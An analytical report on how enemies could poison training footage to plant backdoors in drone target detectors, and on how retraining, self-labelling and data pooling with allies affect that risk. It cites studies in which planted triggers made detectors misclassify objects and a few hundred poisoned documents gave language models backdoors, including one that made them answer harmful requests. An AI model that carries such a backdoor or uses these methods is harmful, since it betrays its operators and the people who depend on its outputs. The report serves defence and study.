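Mislabelling alone could explain the results, without a backdoor. Suppose the detector doesn't learn to use the patch, and 30% of the similar-looking tanks in its training data are labelled "truck". To minimise its average loss, it would give "truck" a probability of about 0.3 and "tank" about 0.7, so it would still classify most of them as tanks. At a 40% share, the probabilities would be about 0.4 and 0.6, close enough for small differences between pictures to make it misclassify many more tanks. Errors would therefore climb steeply between 20% and 40% with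 or without a patch, and patch size wouldn't matter. The averages in the table fit this pattern and are nearly identical for the two detectors. However, this is an after-the-fact explanation that the study did not test.

If this is right, the experiment measured crude label flipping, and the attack success rates overstate the patch's effect. The study says even a 17.3% success rate could be a problem in operations. A detector that confuses vehicles that often could be a problem, but the enemy would not be able to trigger the confusion at will.

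The dataset limits what the result can show in either direction. The vehicles fill much of the picture and most photographs were taken from the ground, whereas a tank in drone footage may be a dozen pixels long. The researchers pasted the patches in digitally, so the result doesn't show how a printed patch on a real vehicle would perform. They say they would need a larger, more representative dataset to make definitive statements.

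A detector may also have exploitable faults that nobody planted. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, call these "natural Trojans". A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them. A targeting model that has mostly seen trucks on roads could likewise fail to recognise a truck in a field. An enemy who discovered such a fault could exploit it without poisoning any frames. This also means a developer can't conclude that a detector was poisoned just because an odd marking fools it.

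### The same attack on other data

TNO adapted its attack from *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which had much better results. That study used standard collections of everyday photographs, poisoned some of the images, and trained two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, on them. With 10% of the images poisoned, a small chessboard pattern made the detectors detect a person who wasn't there in 95% to 98% of attempts. With 20% poisoned, an attack that hid real people from the detectors succeeded in 55% to 80% of attempts. The attack that TNO adapted, in which one patch changes the class assigned to every object in the picture, succeeded in 47% to 76% of attempts with 30% poisoned. This attack is harder partly because the patch sits in a corner, away from the objects it is supposed to affect.

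The researchers chose these shares, so a successful attack at 30% doesn't prove that 30% was necessary. In a side experiment, they tried to make sheep disappear instead of people. Few of the photographs contain sheep, so the poisoned share of the whole set was only 1%. The attack still worked 37.2% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the same patch on an unpoisoned detector. The overall share can therefore be misleading when the target is rare. In a made-up collection of 50,000 frames with 400 pictures of one type of air-defence launcher, poisoning 120 of those pictures would affect 0.24% of the collection but 30% of the pictures of that launcher.

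More recent work casts doubt on the 2022 results. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) retested several attacks and found that a detector can put two boxes on one object. If a tank gets one box labelled "truck" and another labelled "tank", the usual measure counts the attack as a success, although the operator still sees the correct label. On everyday photographs, the BadDet attack that relabels a single marked object scored above 99% on this measure, yet the detectors still found the object's true class in 45% to 76% of cases, depending on their design. *BadDet+* concludes that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. Raising the poisoned share either didn't produce the intended fault or ruined the detector's ordinary accuracy.

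Their tests on traffic signs are more worrying and resemble the military case in some ways. The training set was small, about 2,500 images judging by their remark that 50 images were roughly 2% of it. One of the detectors was YOLOv5, which Russia's V2U attack drone reportedly carries. The tests used a blue square on the sign itself, as a painted mark would be on a truck. The square changed the class that YOLOv5 reported in 97% of attempts, and the detector still reported the true class in only 3%. On photographs of real signs with a physical square attached, the figures were 82% and 22%. The researchers say they ran older attacks at the original settings, which here would mean poisoning 30% of the training set, or about 750 images. That is hard to reconcile with a statement elsewhere in the study that the attack works only above 50%, so the minimum remains unclear. Even so, the detector evidently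 learned the square, so TNO's weak results don't prove that small vehicle detectors are safe.

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) poisoned 30% of the images to make the model misclassify objects and 70% to make it miss them. In a collection of about 118,000 training images, that is about 35,400 and 82,600 images. They also assumed that the attacker controls training and publishes the finished model for others to download, which an enemy in front of a camera cannot do.

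Their preliminary tests show that a simple trigger can fail when its size or position changes. A detector trained with a trigger 50 pixels wide responded to it 87% of the time at that size, but less than 10% of the time when the trigger shrank to 10 pixels. A painted mark shrinks by the same factor in drone footage when the drone climbs to five times its original height. When the trigger was in a single corner during training, its average success rate elsewhere in the picture was 5.9%. The full attack overcomes much of this by varying the trigger's size, position and viewing angle during training. An enemy at the front doesn't control how his vehicles are filmed, so any such variety would depend on the drone crews.

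### When a small number is enough

The strongest evidence that small amounts of poisoned data can be enough comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each of these documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the phrase.

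The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the text, the attacker would have needed far more documents for the large models than for the small ones.

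In a second set of experiments, closer to what drone developers do, the researchers fine-tuned existing models on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples plus some poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success rate, and a hundred times more clean data made little difference.

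The paper covers only a few simple backdoors and leaves open whether more complicated behaviour would take more examples. The attacker in its tests could also write anything into each example, including the answer the model was supposed to learn. For a detector, that would mean controlling both the picture and the label.

A detector may not behave the same way. The researchers suggest that large models may learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data. A detector that fits on a $50 guidance module is far smaller than any model they trained and might need more examples to learn a trigger. But the researchers fine-tuned their models for one pass through the data, while TNO trained its detectors for 30 passes, so each poisoned image had 30 chances to influence the model.

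TNO's results don't contradict the language-model study as directly as they seem to. Even if all 1,456 images had been used for training, a 20% share would have been only 291 images, and 40% only 582. The experiment therefore combined a large share of poisoned images with a small number of them, and its results don't show which of the two limited the attack. Keeping the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones would settle this, but none of these detector studies did so.

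### Share against count

If k of the N frames in a training set are poisoned, the poisoned share is p = k/N. When an attack requires a certain share, the enemy must poison ten times as many frames in a set ten times larger. If it requires only a certain number of poisoned frames, adding clean ones doesn't help the defender.

The hypothetical drone unit from the first section, with its 50,000 old frames and 5,000 new ones, shows how much this matters.

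| Training set | 20% poisoned | 30% poisoned | 40% poisoned | What share 250 frames would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New batch only (5,000 frames) | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Old frames plus new batch (55,000) | 11,000 | 16,500 | 22,000 | 0.45% |
| Whole Avengers Labs collection (5 million) | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.005% |

The last column only converts the language-model result into frames. It is not an estimate of what a detector attack needs.

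The unit's choice of training set matters more than the size of its archive. Suppose an enemy could poison every frame in the newest batch. If the unit trains on all 55,000 frames, the poisoned share is 9.1%, less than half the share at which TNO's attack still mostly failed. If the unit fine-tunes on the new batch alone, the enemy can reach 30% by poisoning 1,500 frames. At thirty frames a second, that is 50 seconds of video, whereas 1.5 million frames is almost 14 hours. Small fine-tuning sets therefore reduce the number of frames an attacker must poison whenever the attack's success depends on the poisoned share.

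When an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned frames and not their share of the dataset, the attacker needs as many for a small dataset as for a large one, so a larger dataset doesn't protect the defender. Developers who feel safe because the national collection holds 5 million frames are assuming that success depends on the share.

Whether an attack needs a certain number of poisoned frames or a certain share of the training data probably depends on whether clean frames contradict the poison. In the language experiments, the trigger phrase hardly ever occurred in ordinary text, so even a large number of clean documents provided no evidence against the false lesson. The same would be true of a painted symbol that never appears on correctly labelled vehicles, so an attack using one should need only a certain number of poisoned frames. But if the enemy gets ordinary tanks labelled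 as trucks, every correctly labelled tank counters the error, so he should need a certain share of the data. This follows from how training works, but it still has to be tested on detectors.

The number of frames is also a poor measure of how much poisoned data an enemy has supplied. The 250 documents differed from one another, while 250 consecutive frames show the same truck over eight seconds. If the military unit keeps one frame per second to avoid near-copies, 50 seconds of video supplies 50 training frames, and the enemy would have to stay in view for 25 minutes to supply 1,500. He could supply them faster if he used several vehicles or if several drones were watching, but he can't arrange for more drones to watch.

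### What the enemy cannot know

Most of the successful detector attacks described above depended on the attacker rewriting labels. An enemy who controls only the scene has to hope that a Ukrainian labeller makes the right mistake. If labellers got one in ten of his staged frames wrong, he would need 15,000 staged frames to produce 1,500 wrong labels, three times as many as the whole batch contains. (The one-in-ten rate is invented, and a good decoy might do much better.)

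Clean-label attacks do not depend on such a mistake. Liezenga and colleagues note that researchers have built stealthy clean-label attacks on models that classify whole images, and that these attacks poison only a small share of the training data. They warn that the danger would be much greater if someone adapted the attacks to detectors. Researchers have at least begun to do so. Dunnett and colleagues retested a 2023 clean-label attack on detectors. When the marks varied in size with the objects, the original attack made 32% to 38% of marked objects disappear. A version trained on marks of varying size made 55% to 80% disappear but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. Both versions edited image files, which is much easier than getting an opponent's drone to record the same pictures.

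The enemy also doesn't know which frames will end up in training. If 250 poisoned frames were spread at random through the Avengers Labs collection, a developer who took 50,000 frames from it would get two or three of them. The enemy would have to poison 25,000 frames for 250 to reach that developer by chance. But if all 250 matched the category the developer asked for, they would all end up in the training set and make up 0.5% of it. The enemy can improve the odds by guessing what developers will want, which is sometimes easy. After a new camouflage pattern appears, for example, developers will want pictures of it.

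The model's design can also determine whether the attack works at all. In the traffic-sign tests, with the mark in a fixed place, one attack that relied only on poisoned data hid 94% of marked signs from a detector called DINO, 65% from YOLOv5 and 4% from Faster R-CNN. When the mark's position varied, the YOLOv5 figure fell to 17%. TNO's team found no pattern that an attacker could have used to choose a patch size, and thought he would need trial and error that he probably couldn't carry out unnoticed.

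Watching which vehicles the drones attack gives the enemy only rough feedback. A truck may escape attack because the operator chose another target, the drone's link failed or its battery ran low. The enemy also can't tell which version of a model the drone carried, or whether the poisoned frames were ever used to train it. A labeller or engineer working for the enemy could answer many of these questions, which helps explain why Conti ranks recruiting an insider as the surest method.

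## What repeated retraining does to poisoned data

A unit that retrains every two weeks takes in new footage 26 times a year. These frequent updates may reduce the effect of poison, since every clean batch dilutes the bad frames and corrects the model. But poison could also build up, since the enemy gets 26 chances a year to add it instead of two or three. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues expect constant updating to weaken ordinary poisoning attacks, but they list slow poisoning spread over many updates as an open problem.

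Both claims can be true, depending on what the unit does with its old frames and whether each new model starts from the previous one.

### Three ways to treat old footage

The hypothetical unit from the earlier sections has 50,000 old frames and adds 5,000 new ones every two weeks. Suppose the enemy poisons 500 frames in one batch and then stops. Suppose the unit trains every model from the same clean starting point, so that only the data matters. Let N₀ be the number of old frames, n the size of a batch, m the number of poisoned frames in the bad batch, and k the number of retraining cycles since that batch.

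If the unit trains on everything it has collected, the poisoned share is

p(k) = m / (N₀ + (k + 1)n).

The poisoned share is 500 / 55,000 = 0.91% at first and 500 / 105,000 = 0.48% ten cycles later, and it keeps falling without reaching zero.

If the unit trains on a moving window of the last w batches, the share is

p(k) = m / (wn) while k < w, and 0 afterwards.

A window of four batches holds 20,000 frames, so the poisoned share is 2.5% for four cycles, or eight weeks, and then drops to zero. The same formula with w = 1 covers training on only the newest batch, where the share is 10% for one cycle and then zero.

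A longer window therefore lowers the poisoned share of the training set and lengthens the time the poisoned frames stay in it by the same factor. This helps if the attack needs a large share of the data, because 2.5% may do nothing where 10% would work. But if the attack needs only a certain number of frames, a longer window increases the risk, since all 500 stay in the training set for eight weeks instead of two. In that case, keeping all footage is the worst choice, because the 500 frames help to train every later model.

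Ukraine's central archive appears, from public information, to keep all its footage. The defence ministry says it constantly adds new frames, according to Interfax-Ukraine. But a company that requests only recent footage of one vehicle type may in practice be retraining on data from only a short period.

### An enemy who poisons every batch

An enemy with a working method has little reason to stop after one batch. If he poisons m frames in every batch, the poisoned share after j batches is jm / (N₀ + jn) for a unit that keeps all its data. For a unit with a window, the share rises until the window is full and then stays at m/n. The table compares this with the single bad batch, using the same invented numbers.

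| Training data | One bad batch: at once | One bad batch: ten cycles later | Every batch bad: after 4 batches | Every batch bad: after 26 batches | Poisoned frames in the set after 26 bad batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything collected | 0.91% | 0.48% | 2.9% | 7.2% | 13,000 |
| Last four batches | 2.5% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 2,000 |
| Newest batch only | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 500 |

An enemy who controls a tenth of the incoming footage can never control more than a tenth of the training set, however long he continues. The old clean frames slow the growth of his share, which is still 7.2% after a year.

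If the unit keeps all its footage, poisoned frames accumulate without limit. Suppose the enemy poisons 50 frames per batch, or 1%. After a year the unit has collected 1,300 of them, while a unit that keeps only the last four batches never holds more than 200. If detectors resemble language models, in which a few hundred poisoned examples were enough regardless of the amount of clean data, a patient enemy could succeed against the full archive and fail against the four-batch window.

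### Why deleting frames doesn't clean the model

The arithmetic so far covers only the data. A developer may save time by starting each update from the previous version's parameters (often called weights). The bad batch helped set those parameters, and every later version builds on them. The model may therefore still have the fault even when the table shows a poisoned share of 0% in its training set.

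Whether later clean batches repair the damage depends on whether they contain evidence against it. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, give the mathematics for continual learning, in which a model trains on one dataset after another without returning to the earlier ones. Reduced to a single parameter, each update in their framework picks the new value v that minimises

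average loss on the new batch + ½h(v − u)²,

where u is the old value and h sets how firmly the update holds on to it. Suppose the loss on clean frames is ½g(v − c)², where c is the correct value and g measures how strongly those frames constrain the parameter. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v − c = [h / (g + h)] × (u − c).

Each clean update multiplies the leftover error by h / (g + h). If g equals h, the error halves with each update, and about 0.1% of it remains after ten clean updates. If g is zero, the factor is 1 and the error never shrinks.

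By the same reasoning as for the amount of poison an attack needs, g should be large for tanks mislabelled as trucks and close to zero for a backdoor, whose trigger never appears in clean frames. But a real detector is not linear, and each of its parameters can affect several behaviours, so ordinary training may damage a backdoor by accident. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

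The surest remedy is to go back to a trusted model from before the poisoning and retrain it on data without the poisoned frames. Both steps are necessary, because the earlier model may learn the same fault if those frames stay in the data, and retraining the poisoned model on clean frames may not remove the fault.

The computing cost is modest for small detectors. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of frames, so if one round on 5,000 frames took two hours (an invented figure), a window of 20,000 would take eight hours. A full year's archive of 180,000 would take three days. The harder costs are elsewhere:

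- The unit has to know roughly when the poisoning began, or it may choose a base that already contains the fault.
- A unit that deleted its old footage can't teach the base what later versions learned from it, so it loses that knowledge.
- Someone has to test the rebuilt model and load it onto every drone, because deleting frames from the archive does nothing to a drone already in the field.

The base may also come from outside. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models that developers rely on. A unit that starts from a free model may trust it only because nobody has found a problem yet.

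### Whether backdoors survive clean training

The most relevant experiment is in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), by Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, who also wrote *BadDet+*. They planted backdoors in three kinds of detector, including YOLOv5, then tried to remove them using a small set of clean images. The defender in their test didn't know what the trigger looked like or whether it made objects disappear or change class.

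Ordinary fine-tuning mostly failed to remove the attack. The median attack success rate was still 94.5% after training on 500 clean everyday photographs, and 72.2% after training on 100 clean images of traffic signs. The detectors kept 98% of their accuracy on clean photographs and slightly improved on clean signs, so a developer who checked only accuracy on clean images would have thought the update had gone well.

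The researchers then tried a more targeted repair. Their software takes a clean image and searches for small changes to one object that make the detector misclassify or miss it, then trains the detector to give the right answer despite those changes. Because a backdoor is already a weakness in the detector, the search tends to find changes related to it even when the trigger is unknown. The best version cut the median attack success rate to 16.3% on photographs and 3.7% on signs, but it also reduced the detector's ordinary accuracy by about a tenth. Attacks that make objects disappear were harder to remove, with median success rates of 37.9% on photographs and 25.1% on signs after the same repair.

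The repair could fit into a retraining cycle of weeks. Repairing YOLOv5 on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, took about two seconds for every eight images, so thirty passes over 500 images would take about an hour. Combat units would find it harder to meet the other requirement, a set of images they know to be clean.

The experiment probably overstates how well a backdoor from the battlefield would survive. Many of the tested attacks came from BadDet+, which changes the training procedure as well as the images, and an enemy who is only being filmed can't change the procedure. The clean sets were also small. The hypothetical unit would train on 5,000 new frames at its next update, and none of the tests measured the effect of that much clean data or of ten such batches in a row.

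Backdoors in other kinds of model have also survived retraining on clean data, although those attackers had advantages too. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, with 1% of its training data poisoned. The trigger worked in 86.4% of attempts at first, 77.4% after 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning and 73.4% after 5,000. The robot's success at ordinary tasks also fell over the 5,000 steps, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the trigger's decline may reflect worse performance overall. The attacker had fused the backdoor into the model's parameters, which takes more access than supplying footage.

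*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that a backdoor designed to persist in a language model kept a 100% success rate after further training on a closely related task. An enemy who paints a symbol on a truck has no comparable way to tune his attack, so the result shows that a backdoor can survive retraining, but not how often an ordinary one does.

The evidence is strong enough to rule out a policy of assuming that the next few clean updates will remove a backdoor. Even deliberate repair may leave a residual fault, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that none remains.

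### Poisoning a model that keeps learning

Besides planting backdoors, an enemy may want to make the whole model worse over time. Hu and Duan analyse this kind of attack, assuming a strong attacker who knows the current model and dataset. Their results depend on how many batches the attacker poisons, how large the changes are, and whether they push the data in a consistent direction.

If an attacker poisons only a limited number of batches, the model can recover, provided the defender checks each update. Hu and Duan prove an upper limit on the remaining error that grows with K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned batches and T is the total. With ten poisoned batches, K²/T falls from 1 to 0.1 as the total grows from 100 to 1,000. But if the attacker poisons 100 of the 1,000, the ratio rises to 10. Retraining is therefore guaranteed to wash out the poison only if the attacker stops, not if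 he keeps poisoning the same fraction of batches.

The worst case is frequent poisoning that consistently pushes in one direction. Hu and Duan show that no method of the type they study can then guarantee that the model converges on the right answer, because the malicious changes look statistically the same as real ones. For example, if more striped trucks appear in the footage, the Russians could be repainting their fleet or just driving the same few trucks past the drones. If the malicious changes are limited in size and scattered in direction, like noise, the model can still converge, but more slowly.

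Their check compares the two latest updates. When the difference jumps well above its recent average, the system discards both updates and returns to the version before them, because the comparison doesn't show which one was bad. The researchers tested this by dividing standard image collections into 100 batches and poisoning ten at random. The check detected every attack, and accuracy stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model. In the test with a pretrained model, accuracy without the check remained "deceptively stable", so a developer watching only the test score would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

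This is encouraging, but the check is better suited to laboratory conditions than to war. The proof assumes that the distribution of clean data stays the same, whereas armies retrain because their data changes. New camouflage would also make an update unusually large, and the check might reject it. If a unit retrains every two weeks, each alarm discards four weeks of updates. The attacks in the tests were aimed at general accuracy, so it is unclear whether the check would detect a backdoor, which may need only a small change to the model.

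The same experiments offer some support for keeping old footage. One of the methods tested, iCaRL, stores clean examples from earlier batches and mixes them with each new batch. When only a few batches were bad, it held up better than a method that only limits how far the parameters can move, because the stored examples kept counteracting the bad data. It did significantly worse under frequent, noise-like poisoning. The advantage also depends on the stored examples being clean, which a unit can't assume if it has been adding to its archive while facing an active enemy.

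Defences against poisoning may also work less well when a unit trains only on the newest batch. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. Many look for outliers. In a set of 55,000 frames, 500 poisoned ones may stand out, but an enemy could supply so many of the frames in a single batch that they look normal.

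### When the model labels its own training data

Errors can also build up without an attacker. Drawing boxes by hand is slow, so a team can have the current model draw them and people correct the result, which is called pre-labelling. Model labels used for training without correction are called pseudo-labels. Public accounts don't make clear whether Ukrainian labellers work this way, but a ministry that already runs a detector on its drone video has an obvious reason to try it.

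Pre-labelling creates a loop, because the current model's mistakes can become the next model's training data. Missed vehicles are the main danger. The loss formula treats a vehicle without a box as background, so the frame trains the next model to ignore it. If the ministry's claimed 70% recall applied to a new batch and labellers found half of the missed vehicles, 150 of every 1,000 vehicles would still go into training as background.

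The loop can correct itself or get worse, depending on how careful the labellers are. Consider one group of similar-looking vehicles, such as trucks under nets at dusk. If the current model boxes a share r of them and people add a share a of the rest, the share that ends up with a label is

c = r + a(1 − r).

As with mislabelled tanks, the next model's confidence should roughly match the labels, so it will be about c. Suppose the model draws a box whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5. If r is 0.3 and labellers add 40% of what the model missed, c is 0.58, and the next model will find most of these trucks. If they add only 20%, c is 0.44, and the next model may stop reporting such trucks altogether. From then on, the only labels come from people. (This is a simplification with invented numbers, since real vehicles differ and developers set different thresholds.)

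Studies of human labellers give mixed evidence on how careful people are with a model's suggestions:

- In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelled passages of text. The median expert accepted 17% of wrong label suggestions unchanged. Experts who got suggestions added fewer labels of their own, although they ended up finding slightly more in total than those who worked without help.
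- *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weak tendency to under-report errors in a model's suggestions. The accuracy of the first few suggestions didn't affect how people treated later ones, so labellers did not seem to develop lasting trust.
- *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) tested an interface that showed labellers how certain a model was about its boxes. They edited the confident boxes less often than people who didn't see this information. That saves time if the confidence is justified, but a poisoned detector can be confident and wrong.

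None of these people were checking combat footage under time pressure, so the 17% is only a rough guide.

Retraining a detector on its own labels can also improve it. *GiPL* (2026) describes an object detector that repeatedly labels new images and trains on the results. It accepts only high-confidence boxes and always keeps the original human labels in the training set, which the paper presents as a positive cycle. *Self-Supervised Calibration of Scientific Instruments Using Physical Consistency Constraints* (2026) describes resetting the whole network after every round of pseudo-labelling, so that early mistakes could not persist in the parameters and be reinforced. Both methods assume that nobody is trying to supply misleading images.

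*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes a similar loop in models that generate text or pictures, which deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on their own output. Rare patterns disappear first, and common ones take over. Adding real data in every round, instead of replacing it with generated data, slows or prevents this. The comparison is loose because detectors don't generate their own images, but it suggests that careless pre-labelling would first worsen detection of half-hidden and unusual vehicles.

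Xie and Hu distinguish this kind of decline from data poisoning because no attacker causes it, and the same distinction applies to the self-labelling loop. The loop's errors follow the model's existing weaknesses rather than an attacker's choices. The decline also appears without a trigger, so a held-out test set should reveal it, as long as people labelled that set from scratch. If the same model pre-labelled the test set, the vehicles it missed may be missing from the test labels too, which would make its recall look better than it is.

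An enemy can still benefit from the loop just by driving marked tanks past a drone. Suppose a backdoor makes the detector call tanks with a certain symbol "truck", and 500 frames of such tanks appear in the next batch. If labellers accept 17% of the wrong suggestions, 85 newly mislabelled frames enter the training set, which may no longer contain the original poisoned frames.

Even if a unit retrains from a trusted base model, reusing the old model's labels could bring a backdoor back. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found that some specially designed backdoors pass to a new model trained only on the old one's outputs for clean images, though this doesn't always happen. A unit that rebuilds its detector after an attack should therefore also discard the poisoned model's labels or have people recheck them.

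## What changes when units and allies pool data

A poisoned batch of footage can reach only one model if the unit that filmed it keeps it to itself. In Ukraine, much of the footage goes into shared collections, where dozens of companies and now foreign partners train models on it. Pooling mixes the bad frames with more good ones, but it also lets the bad frames reach more models.

### Who shares what with whom

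Ukraine first gave allies data and later let them train models where it keeps the data. In June 2025, Britain and Ukraine agreed to feed front-line data sets into British production lines, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). On 12 March 2026, Ukraine's defence minister said that allies could train drone software on the country's battlefield data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Livingstone notes that Ukraine had already shared combat training data with allies, but that Britain was the first foreign country to get access to the training platform. Allies may therefore still hold some older copies of the data outside the platform.

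Britain's access rests on a legally non-binding declaration that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The *Joint Declaration of Intent*, published by the UK government, provides for jointly developed models, secure routes for data and computing, and "joint assurance". It doesn't define assurance, which normally means gathering evidence that a system works as intended.

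In September the British defence ministry opened a competition for up to 12 companies, whose proposals must meet both British and Ukrainian requirements, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. Both armies could therefore end up using the same model. The first pilot projects are less directly related to targeting. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes one that turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors for guarding bases and another that explores low-power AI chips. But a defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Britain was also considering using the data to identify targets (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

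Denmark followed on 18 November. Its Defence AI Centre can now train, fine-tune and evaluate models on Avengers Labs, and Danish companies and research institutions may join later, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026).

Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Ukraine charges nothing for the data but requires companies to give its armed forces licences for the software they build with it. If Ukrainian units fly with a British company's AI model, their video can go back into DELTA and help train the next model.

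| Collection | Who supplies the footage | Who trains on it | Can they inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave1 Dataroom | Ukrainian service members | more than 130 Ukrainian companies | they can access structured datasets; details unclear |
| Avengers Labs | mostly DELTA users | more than 30 Ukrainian companies, up to 12 British ones, Denmark's Defence AI Centre | foreign partners have no direct access |
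| EView | undisclosed | approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries | unclear |

Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, added more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage to EView, its commercial library. The company describes the footage as already labelled and verified but doesn't disclose who supplies it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026). At thirty frames a second, 500,000 hours is 54 billion frames, more than 10,000 times the Avengers Labs collection. People cannot have drawn boxes on all of them, so either most frames have no boxes or software drew many of them. A customer would need to know which, and whether any of the video also appears in Ukraine's own collections.

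### Dilution against spread

Suppose 20 units each collect 5,000 frames, and one unit's batch includes 500 poisoned frames. If each unit trains a model only on its own footage, one model trains on data that is 10% poisoned and the other 19 train on clean data. If the units pool their footage, the poisoned share falls to 500 in 100,000, or 0.5%, but all 20 models train on the poisoned frames.

Suppose one of U units has poisoned data, and all units contribute equal amounts. Let s(p) be the chance that an attack works on a model whose training data has a poisoned share of p. The expected number of affected models is s(p) without pooling and U × s(p/U) with it. Pooling data from 20 units lowers this number if cutting the poisoned share to a twentieth cuts the chance of success to less than a twentieth. If success depends only on the number of poisoned frames, not their share, pooling multiplies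 the expected number of affected models by 20.

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the attack has a 40% chance of working on the unit that trains alone.

| What the chance of success depends on | Chance per model after pooling | Affected models without pooling | Affected models with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, with no effect below 5% | 0% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Square of the share | 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.02 |
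| Share, in proportion | 2% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Number of poisoned frames | 40% | 0.4 | 8 |

TNO's experiment on military vehicles looks more like the upper rows, because the attack's success rose much faster than the poisoned share of the data. The language-model experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners look like the bottom row. If both patterns hold for combat footage, pooling protects against mislabelled tanks, because other units' frames show tanks with correct labels, but it increases the danger from a painted symbol that no other unit has filmed.

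Pooling can also combine amounts of poison that would be harmless separately. Suppose the enemy gets 50 poisoned frames into each of the 20 batches, perhaps by driving the same marked vehicles along a long stretch of the front. The poisoned share is 1% either way, but a unit that trains alone has 50 poisoned frames, while the pool has 1,000. An attack that needs 250 poisoned frames would fail against each unit's own model but could succeed against any model trained on the pool.

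Dilution also requires the other units to have comparable footage. If only one unit has filmed a new camouflage pattern and developers request footage of it from the platform, nearly all the frames they get will come from that unit. The poisoned share returns to about 10%, and 20 models now train on that data. Developers are most likely to make such a request when they retrain in response to something new, so they may get little dilution in those cases.

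The averages also don't show how failures are distributed. If each of 20 units has a 5% chance per year of collecting a bad batch, and any such batch is enough to plant a fault, separate training affects one of the 20 models per year on average. With pooling, the chance that at least one unit supplies a bad batch is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and when that happens all 20 models have the fault at once.

A shared fault also removes the benefit of a second detector. If DELTA's detector and a drone's detector each miss 30% of vehicles, and their misses are independent, only 9% of vehicles escape both. If they learned the same blind spot from the same frames, the full 30% could escape both. The 30% figure is derived from the Ukrainian ministry's claim of 70% recall, and real detectors are never fully independent. Likewise, an allied British reconnaissance drone is less useful as a check on a Ukrainian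 one if both drones' models came from Avengers Labs.

Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher cited by Slovo i Dilo, warns that data from Ukraine may work less well in wars with other weapons and vehicles. That somewhat limits the danger of poisoning, since a fault tied to a Russian truck matters little where there are no Russian trucks. But Britain and Denmark are preparing to defend themselves against Russia, which would know about any trigger it had planted. A fault could also stay hidden longer in British and Danish models than in Ukraine's, because their drones aren't producing combat results every day.

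### What a locked platform protects

Companies on Avengers Labs bring their models to the data. Slovo i Dilo reports that the companies cannot watch the videos and that the platform runs in an encrypted, isolated environment on cloud servers outside Ukraine. LB.ua adds that British companies cannot download the dataset and must pass Ukrainian export controls before getting access.

These rules make sense for secrecy, because drone footage can reveal where a crew was, what its camera could see and how it searched, and one stolen archive would give Russia years of such material. The rules also limit tampering by partners, whose announced role is to train on the data, not add to it. But they may stop a partner from noticing that a decoy is labelled "tank", or that 3,000 frames of a new truck pattern show the same three trucks.

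Anonymisation makes poisoned footage harder to detect. If one crew supplied most of the strange frames in a single afternoon, that would be a warning sign, but an anonymised dataset may no longer contain the crew's name, the place or the exact time. The ministry could replace each crew's name with a random code and use the same code on all of that crew's frames. Partners could then see that 250 frames came from one source without learning who or where it was. Public descriptions of the platform don't specify which fields the ministry removes.

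Even with full access to the database, a partner would have to inspect samples or use software. The UK Ministry of Defence counts more than 6 million object detections in it, and a person spending ten seconds on each would need almost 17,000 hours, about a month's work for a hundred people. The platform could allow both sampling and software checks without releasing the archive. For instance, a few cleared British inspectors could view random frames on site, or a partner's checking software could run inside the secure environment and return only totals.

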